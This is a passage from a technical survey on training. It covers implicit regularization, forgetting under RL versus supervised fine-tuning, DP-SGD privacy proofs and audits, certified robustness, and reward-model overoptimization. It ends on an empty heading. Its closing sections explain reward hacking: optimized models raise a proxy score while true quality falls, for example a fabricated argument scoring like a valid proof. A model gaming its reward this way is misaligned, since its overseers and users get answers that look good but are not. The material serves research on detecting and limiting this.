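As x grows, the norms all go to infinity while the *effective rank* falls. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a matrix contains, on a continuous scale. It is 2 at x = 0, about 1.06 at x = 10, and approaches 1 in the limit. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that low rank describes the preference better than any norm. They found a similar tendency in experiments with tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions.

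The theorem assumes infinitely small steps and a particular balance between the starting matrices, but the effect also appeared in runs with small finite steps and unbalanced starting values. It weakens gradually as the lower-right entry in the data moves slightly away from zero. Even a tiny counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim about norms. This one also shows a risk in measuring an implicit regularizer by fitting a norm penalty, since the fit will return a number even when no norm is the right description.

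### Estimating the hidden penalty

Rudoler and colleagues propose a way to measure an implicit regularizer in networks too complicated for a derivation. The analyst first chooses a family of penalties R(θ, Λ), where θ are the network's weights and Λ the unknown strengths. If the trained weights θ̂ were a minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the two gradients would cancel:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta,\Lambda)=-\nabla L(\hat\theta).$$

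A program computes the gradient of the loss over the whole training set and finds the Λ that comes closest to satisfying this equation. For many families this is an ordinary linear regression with one equation per weight. The quality of the match is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{grad}}=1-\frac{\|\nabla L+\nabla R\|^2}{\|\nabla L\|^2},$$

which is one for a perfect match and zero if the penalty explains nothing. The analyst then removes the component under study from the training procedure, retrains with the estimated penalty in its place, and compares the new model with the original.

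In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, suppose a run from (0, 0) stops early at (0.8, 1.6). The gradient of the loss there is (−1, −2), and the gradient of a squared-length penalty with λ = 1.25 cancels it exactly. Retraining with that penalty gives (0.8, 1.6) again. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights is also a good match, 0.90 at its best strength of 1.5. But retraining with it gives (0, 2.125), a model that ignores its first input.

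Even a perfect match at one point does not identify the penalty, since very different functions can have the same gradient there. A poor match may come from noisy gradients or poorly fitted strengths. A network that is still improving has a nonzero gradient because training is unfinished, and this can look like the effect of regularization. If the loss has reached zero, its gradient is also zero and the match is undefined. The procedure therefore cannot explain the difference between (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) from the endpoints.

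Rudoler and colleagues first tested their method on cases with known answers. They trained small networks with explicit penalties on the absolute and squared weights, using 36 combinations of penalty strengths and ten data sets for each. The method accurately recovered penalties of moderate strength. Weak penalties affected the weights too little to be recovered accurately, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the method could not distinguish the two penalties.

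In a linear regression with ten weights, theory predicts that early stopping acts like a penalty with 55 separate strengths, but one trained model gives only ten equations for estimating them. Combining models trained on ten data sets recovered the whole penalty. With a single model and a simplified penalty of ten strengths, the estimate differed from the theory, yet retraining with it reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly. Matching the original weights therefore shows that a penalty can replace early stopping on that data set, but not that it is the true penalty.

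Rudoler and colleagues also tested whether the method would recover the coefficient of η/4 in Barrett and Dherin's penalty. They compared real steps with an accurate numerical solution of gradient flow. Comparing them with −η∇L would have shown no difference, because that is the step gradient descent takes. They report that the method recovered the coefficient, and they treat this as a calibration of the method, not as evidence that the penalty explains test accuracy.

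The case without a known answer was *dropout*, which switches off random units of a network during training to reduce overfitting. In linear models, theory relates dropout to a penalty on squared weights. The researchers trained 480 networks on handwritten digits, with dropout rates from 0 to 50%, and fitted a squared-weight penalty to each. In narrow networks, the estimated strength of the penalty rose at high dropout rates, as one might expect, but the match was poor.

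They then took ten networks trained with 30% dropout and retrained each from the same starting weights without it:

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, estimated penalty | 97.85% |

The penalty did nothing to replace dropout. All the networks classified every training example correctly, so training accuracy could not have revealed the failure. Detecting it required retraining and a test on new digits.

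### Reinforcement learning that stays near its starting point

Developers can update a language model already in use with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains it to reproduce example answers from an outside source, or with *on-policy* reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it has just written. Both methods can teach the model a new task, but they can also make it worse at old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

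In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs between new and old skills. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left older skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and training used no explicit KL penalty.

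Suppose a model answers a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Removing A and keeping the ratio of B to C gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence from this new policy to the original is 0.92 nats, the lowest possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain only C leads to an equally accurate policy with a divergence of 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to the original.

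Two comparisons separated the source of the answers from other differences between the methods. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results like those of full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers, all from outside sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The results depended on whether the model itself had written the answers, not on whether it learned from mistakes.

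In a small experiment, a network learned to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as correct. The divergence from the original network on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage does not belong to reinforcement learning as such. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. (The best predictor averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the theorem concerns the divergence averaged over the new model's, but in the digit experiment the two predicted almost equally well.)

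Later work weakens the claim that this divergence always predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More divergence went with more forgetting on one data set, but the correlation was often negative on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rests on only six trained models. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect such exceptions. Limiting the divergence on a new task protects an old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. The limit on forgetting that the paper proves depends on the divergence measured on the old task.

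Other researchers dispute how general the comparison with supervised fine-tuning is. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) claims in its subtitle that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than people think. It points out that some studies used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone, and it cites evidence that smaller learning rates can reduce forgetting while new-task performance stays comparable. This objection is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues, who varied the settings of both methods.

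The source of the example answers also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on answers written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The fine-tuned Qwen model also beat the reinforcement-learning models on graduate-level science questions outside its training data. This fits the result with specially chosen labels, since a related model's answers are probably closer to what the student would have written.

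Theory favours reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning only in some cases. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning can forget less when the starting policy has a single peak, and that reinforcement learning is more robust when there are several, as there probably are in language models. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the reinforcement-learning objective preserves old behaviour at its optimum, but the target distribution already contains that behaviour. The evidence indicates that on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model, but it does not justify using reinforcement learning as a substitute for testing the old skills.

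### Changing the optimizer, batch size or data order

A change to the training procedure can remove an implicit property without changing the final loss. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In the example with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the second gradient is always twice the first, and Adam removes this difference. From (0, 0), it moves both weights equally and reaches (1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2). Both solutions have zero loss, but Adam's is the one that minimizes the largest weight.

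The penalty on steep slopes changes too. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) proves that Adam's version involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and that Adam typically makes this sum harder to reduce. A team that switched from gradient descent to Adam to save time could reverse a preference it had been relying on.

Optimizer details also affect the three-answer model. Very small ordinary gradient steps on the logits favour whichever correct answer is already more likely. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, B has a probability of 0.95 and C only 0.04. The divergence is then 1.02 nats, while the minimum for that accuracy is 0.86. Natural gradient descent, which measures steps by how much they change the policy, would keep the original proportion of three to one and so reach that minimum.

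Batch size affects the strength of the slope penalty. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) shows that with small batches, each step follows the batch's own loss plus η/4 times the square of that loss's gradient. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −1, the full gradient is 1 and so is its square, but the squared batch gradients average 5. Smaller batches therefore add a penalty on disagreement between batches. If a team enlarges its batches to use more hardware, this added penalty shrinks.

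The order of the data has an effect of similar size. Suppose one batch pulls a weight towards 0 and another pulls it equally hard towards 1, with a curvature of 1 and steps of 0.2. If the batches alternate, the weight settles at 0.556 after each cycle that ends with the second batch. In the reverse order it settles at 0.444, and full-batch training gives 0.5. With steps of 0.02, the two orders give 0.505 and 0.495. Some preferences stay the same under such changes. In linear regression starting from zero weights, every plain gradient step is a combination of the input examples, so training that reaches zero loss arrives at the same smallest solution whatever the batch size or order.

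For language models, it is safest to assume that each change to the training setup needs a new measurement. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the number format can make an algorithm appear to have a property it lacks. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, performance was identical but the sparsity disappeared, because the 16-bit format had been rounding the smallest updates to zero. They did not study reinforcement learning on samples from an older policy.

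## Enforcing privacy and robustness limits that can only be bounded

A trainer who needs a firm limit cannot rely on a tendency of the optimizer. A hospital that trains a model on patient records may need to limit what the model reveals about any one patient. The maker of an image classifier may need its answers to stay the same when someone alters a picture slightly. Both limits concern a worst case, over all possible records and attacks for the hospital and over all small changes to a picture for the classifier. In general, nobody can compute this worst case exactly, but a proof can show that it is no worse than one value, and an attack can show that it is at least as bad as another. If both values are valid, the true value lies between them, as in bidirectional Monte Carlo.

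### The definition of differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can change the outcome of training. Let D and D′ be data sets that differ in a single record, and let A(D) be the model that a randomized training program produces from D. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

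Here ε (epsilon) limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra probability that the ratio does not cover.

Suppose an attacker examines a model and guesses whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the attacker's true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly guesses yes for 1% of the models trained without the record can correctly guess yes for at most 7.4% of those trained with it. With ε = 8, the factor e^ε is almost 3,000, so the bound rules out very little.

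### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The standard private training method is *DP-SGD*, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In the version that Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) set out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, each step has four parts:

1. The program puts each record into the batch independently, with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than C to length C.
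3. It adds up these clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the model.

Without clipping, one unusual record could have a gradient so large that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping ensures that adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most C, which is 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. To tell whether the record was included, someone who sees the noisy sum must therefore distinguish between two bell curves whose centres are at most that far apart.

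If σ = 2 and every record is in every batch, the curves are half a standard deviation apart, and an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% has a true positive rate of at most 3.4%. The distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 16 steps it is two standard deviations and the limit rises to 37%. Random batches slow this growth, because a record has no effect on the steps that leave it out. A *privacy accountant*, a program that adds up the leakage over the whole run, calculates ε for a chosen δ from q, σ and the number of steps. The calculation doesn't depend on the data, so the trainer can choose ε before training starts.

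The result is an upper limit because the proof allows for the worst possible record and a very powerful attacker. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out, this attacker sees the model after every step, whereas a real one may see only the finished model.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, from scratch in this way. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a proven ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and describes the model as the largest openly released one trained with such a guarantee from the start. The noise was only 0.61 times the clipping length, but each sequence had a tiny chance of being in any one batch, which strengthened the guarantee.

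The limit applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a document. The program could split one document across several sequences and sample the same document up to seven times, counting each copy as a separate record. The usual rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of records. For a text that appears in seven sequences, ε is therefore 14 and the factor e^ε is about 1.2 million, so the formal guarantee gives that text almost no protection, even if the actual leakage is small.

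The team also prompted the model with 50-token extracts from about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas all the non-private Gemma models sometimes did. This result is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't give a lower limit on ε.

Privacy also made the model less capable, about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. It correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that it gives a higher percentage of inaccurate facts than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison.

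### Auditing: a lower limit from an attack

A privacy audit uses the definition in reverse. If an attack achieves a certain true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), then

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

With a true positive rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. But the auditor only has estimates of these rates. If they come from 1,000 models trained with the record and 1,000 without it, a 95% confidence level allows for a true positive rate as low as 8.2% and a false positive rate as high as 1.8%. The auditor can then certify only that ε is at least 1.5. With 200 models of each kind, this lower bound drops to 0.56.

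Even if an attack is right about all 2,000 models, it can't show that the privacy parameter ε is above 5.6, because its false positive rate could still be 0.37%. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, much like the limit McAllester and Stratos proved for mutual information.

Training a large model thousands of times for a privacy audit is impractical. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to do the audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many artificial records, called *canaries*, randomly includes or excludes each one from the training data, and guesses after training which ones were included. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) shows that the main obstacle to this method is interference between the effects of different records.

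*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit of this kind, comes much closer to the proven value. Agrawal and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and a proven ε of 8, and the auditor could see the noisy gradient at every step. Each canary's score is the sum of these gradients along the canary's direction. Steinke and colleagues' method, which turns each score into a yes-or-no guess, certified an ε of 3.3. A later method from Mahloujifar and colleagues certified 4.7. Agrawal and colleagues instead fitted one Gaussian to the scores of the included canaries and another to the rest, and calculated an ε of 6.65 from the two curves.

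The new audit gets a tighter bound by assuming the shape of the tails. With the noise level and batch size that *Let's Ask Gauss* lists, the two curves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is about 22%, which gives an ε of only 3.1. Much higher ratios of true to false positives occur only in the far tails, where 5,000 canaries provide almost no data, so the new audit extrapolates from the fitted curves. The extrapolation is reasonable for DP-SGD because each score is a sum over 2,500 noisy steps. Still, the 6.65 figure depends on the scores being Gaussian, an assumption the older audits don't need.

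A tighter audit is better at finding mistakes, because an audit exposes an error only if its lower limit exceeds the claimed ε. Agrawal and colleagues planted three errors in a program with a claimed ε of 8:

| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
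| Twice as many steps as the accounting assumed | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate that the accounting assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The Gaussian method exposed all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method two, and the oldest method none.

A low audited value is hard to interpret, because the attack may be weak. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the records with the largest gradients, and proved that the same ε still holds. At a proven ε of 10, one standard canary gave an audited value of 3.46 on handwritten digits without the filter and zero with it. Either real leakage is far below the proven limit, or existing canaries are too easy to filter out. When the researchers let an attacker set gradients directly and insert 500 copies of a canary just below the filter's threshold, the filter made no difference.

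The choice of canary therefore matters a lot. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on e-mails. Canaries made of unusual but mostly coherent text, written by a language model, produced stronger attacks than earlier kinds of canary.

### A correct proof and a faulty program

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited an open-source program that reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21. At that value, an attack's true positive rate can be at most about 1.23 times its false positive rate. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added, then guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its loss on that image was low. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained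 with the image and 174 of the others. Even after a very cautious allowance for sampling error, these results meant that ε was above 2.79, not 0.21 as claimed.

The cause was a division by the batch size, 4,096. The program averaged the loss over the batch, which made each record's gradient 4,096 times smaller before clipping. The code then treated one record's largest possible effect as another 4,096 times smaller and scaled down the noise to match. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim. They also suggest a check that takes much less computation. A batch's gradient cannot be longer than the batch size times the largest effect of one record, and the faulty code broke this rule.

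An audit like this shows that something is wrong, but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, developed a test that runs a program on two data sets that differ in one record, with the same random numbers and the same noisy outputs. Any other difference between the runs must come from that record. They tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. In Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD, the program calculated the expected batch size from the exact number of records. That number is private if the privacy definition compares data sets with and without a record.

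*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) analyses a leak that arises when code divides the noisy sum by the batch size. The division scales the noise as well, but many proofs cover only the sum. If every record is in the batch and there are 1,000 of them, one more record changes the spread of the noise by 0.1%. An attacker who sees a million coordinates of pure noise can estimate the spread to within about 0.07%, so a single step leaks some information. With 50,000 records, the change is only 0.002%. The paper's audits of four implementations on small data sets found more leakage than the usual proof allows. VaultGemma's accounting avoids the problem by using a definition in which a removed record leaves a blank, so the number of records does not change.

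### Attacks and certificates for small input changes

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed change, such as a change of up to 2/255 of full brightness in each pixel. Finding the worst allowed change exactly is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for many networks (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*).

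An *adversarial attack* searches for a change that makes the classifier err, usually by moving the input up the slope of the loss in small steps within the allowed limit. A better attack might succeed where this one fails, so the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, so the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound. If attacks succeed on 300 of 1,000 inputs and a verifier certifies 600 correctly classified ones, robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%.

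Trainers can minimize either a lower or an upper bound on the worst-case loss. *Adversarial training* minimizes the loss at the worst change an attack has found, which is never more than the true worst-case loss. Lowering this lower bound doesn't guarantee that the true worst-case loss falls, just as lowering the ELBO of a bad output need not make that output rarer. *Certified training* minimizes an upper bound, so if the bound is low enough, the true worst-case loss is guaranteed to be low too.

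### The looseness of interval bounds

The usual upper bound in certified training comes from *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where μ is the centre of each range, r is half its width, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, a unit that replaces negative values with zero, the program applies the same operation to both ends of the range.

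Suppose two units receive the same input, between 0 and 1, and pass it on unchanged. The difference between their outputs is always 0. But each output's range has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5, so the rule gives the difference a centre of 0 and a half-width of 1, which is an interval from −1 to 1. The interval is too wide because the ranges do not capture that the two outputs are always equal.

A loose bound is still valid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an approximation used for certification must include every activation that a real input can produce, though it may include others as well. A loose bound can therefore prevent a qualifying network from being certified, but it can't produce a false certificate.

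Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 plus the difference between the two units. The true lead is always 0.5, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the network gets no certificate. If training shrinks the contribution of both units to 0.4 of its original size, the interval becomes 0.1 to 0.9 and the network is certified, although it still computes the same answer. Training on a loose bound thus favours networks that suit the bound, much as training on the ELBO favours models that suit the encoder. In a real network such units may be useful, and shrinking their contribution can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

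### Why tighter bounds have trained worse models

Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the input, so they can calculate that the difference in the example is zero. But in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with five methods and found that tighter methods produced worse models. IBP, the loosest, gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%. The somewhat tighter hBox gave 83.7%, and CROWN, the tightest, gave 70.2%.

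Jovanović and colleagues prove that with a perfect optimizer, a strictly tighter method would do at least as well, so the problem must lie in the optimization. CROWN's bound can jump. When a ReLU's input may be negative or positive, CROWN uses zero as the lower bound on the output if the input's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and otherwise uses the input itself. The lowest value of this bound is therefore 0 for a range of −1 to 0.99, but −1 for a range of −1 to 1.01. A tiny change in the weights can cause this jump, which can't be predicted from the gradient. DeepZ, another tight method, has no such jumps, but its loss is highly sensitive to changes in the weights, and it reached only 69.8%. IBP has neither problem. When the researchers tried to fix one property of a method, they often made another worse.

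Five years later, the paradox has an explanation but no practical solution. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls IBP the method of choice for certified training, while verifiers for finished networks use tighter bounds. It cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and it also cites attempts to overcome the optimization problems.

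The leading methods now combine attacks with interval bounds. MTL-IBP minimizes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the certified loss. SABR applies IBP to only a small part of the allowed region, around a point that an attack has found. Neither method's loss is reliably an upper or a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to establish the guarantee after training. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods systematically and found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested. SABR was generally better for high accuracy on unaltered inputs, and MTL-IBP for stronger guarantees.

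### What each proof covers

A robustness certificate applies to a finished network, so an error in the training code can make the network worse, but only an error in the verifier can make the certificate false. A privacy proof applies to the training procedure, and the finished weights don't show whether the program added the right amount of noise. Anyone who relies on a stated privacy limit, ε, therefore needs evidence about the code and the training run. However, the privacy limit covers every record, while certified accuracy is measured only on particular test inputs.

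Each proof also covers only the property as defined. For example, a certificate of robustness to small changes in brightness does not apply to a rotated picture, and differential privacy for single sequences does not stop a model from learning a secret that appears in thousands of them.

If the two limits cross, something is wrong. A successful attack on a certified input proves that the certificate or the verifier is wrong. An audited ε well above the proven one is almost as conclusive, since only sampling error or a false assumption in the audit could otherwise explain it. Limits that do not cross are much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds. In the run with twice the planned number of steps, the true ε was 12, but the oldest audit gave 4.3, well below the claimed 8.

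## Optimizing a stand-in for quality and deciding when to stop

Privacy and robustness have exact definitions, so a proof can bound how badly a model violates them. Nobody has such a definition for a good answer to a medical question. People can often tell which of two answers is better, but a training run may need judgments on hundreds of thousands of answers. Trainers therefore optimize a proxy, usually a score that agreed with people's judgments on the answers they reviewed.

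A score used as a stand-in for quality is linked to quality only by a correlation in the data someone collected, and training on the score moves the model's outputs away from that data. Unlike the ELBO, the score is not a bound on its target, and unlike the denoising loss, it does not share its target's gradient.

### Reward models and rubrics

A *reward model* is usually a language model that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the trainer fits r to their choices with the formula

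$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

A lead of 1 point predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A, and a lead of 3 points predicts 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the predictions, so a reward of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer explains when to see a doctor. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but an answer gets no credit for good qualities the rubric omits, and the judge can be wrong about the criteria it does include.

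Both methods reduce many qualities to one number, so very different answers can score the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument. They explain that high scores correspond to real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the target. *Overoptimization* means optimizing a proxy so far that the target gets worse.

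### Choosing the best of 100

The simplest way to optimize a proxy is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each answer's true quality is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. The proxy's standard deviation is then √2. For n = 100, the largest of n standard normal values averages 2.51, so the chosen answer's expected proxy score is 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to a high score on average, so the chosen answer's expected quality is half its expected score, or 1.77.

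*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) sets out the general rule that, for normal variables, quality's share of the winning score equals its share of the total variance. If the error has three times the variance of quality, that share is a quarter. With this worse proxy, the winner's expected proxy score rises to 5.02 while its expected quality falls to 1.25.

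With normal errors, choosing from more answers always improves the winner a little. Heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme much more often, change this. A very high score then most likely comes from a huge error on an answer of ordinary quality. The last column of this table uses errors from a Cauchy distribution, half of which lie between −1 and 1 but which are occasionally enormous:

| Answers to choose from | Winner's expected quality, normal errors | Winner's expected quality, Cauchy errors |
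|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.0006 |

When the proxy's errors have heavy tails, the highest-scoring of three answers is better on average than the highest-scoring of 100. Expected quality still never drops below zero, the average for an answer picked at random, if the errors are independent of quality. A better answer is then at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. Optimization can make answers worse on average than a random pick only if high proxy scores go with low quality, as when padding raises the score but makes the advice harder to find.

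### The proxy curve and the gold curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold measure*, a more trusted measurement kept out of training and used to check a proxy. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's labels, then optimized a language model against each of these proxies. As the language model moved away from its original version, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

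Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. The gain in the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is largest at 4 nats and gone at 16. The reinforcement-learning curve is flatter past its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

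Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a divergence limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

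*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same law fits methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved one for a simplified setting. There is a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The trainer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards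 or of future prompts, and the original policy has no information about the rewards. If K is the KL budget, no policy can improve on the original by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with M comes from counting the responses that the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The largest of N such normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The part with K limits how strongly a policy can favour high rewards while staying close to the original. For the best of 100, with K = 3.6, this limit is 2.69σ. Choosing the best by true quality would achieve 2.51σ, so the limit is fairly tight.

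The stopping advice follows from the minimum of the two terms. Increasing the budget K beyond roughly log(pM) cannot raise the limit, while a smaller budget leaves out improvement that the data could have supported. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the budget would be about 5.7 nats, the same as choosing the best of about 800 answers. Ten times as much data would add 2.3 nats to the budget but increase the achievable gain by less than a fifth.

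In practice nobody knows p, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting the first one. A team whose gold score peaked at 4 nats with 10,000 comparisons could look for the new peak near 6.3 nats after collecting 100,000.

The theorem predicts that quality levels off rather than falls. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly achievable using a construction in which the proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons. The proxy's expected score therefore equals the expected quality, so optimizing it harder does no harm. The fall in quality past the peak must come from mistakes in real reward models that this ideal one avoids.

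To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold measure and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They found each proxy's peak gold score on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. These results barely distinguish the predicted law from log M, which fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage.

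These fits describe the height of the peak rather than the budget at which it occurs, so they support the stopping advice only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human labels. Nobody had compared any of the test responses, so the simplified model, taken literally, allows no gain on them. The law can apply only if p stands for how well a reward model generalizes to new prompts, which is how Aouad and colleagues interpret it.

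### Three training runs

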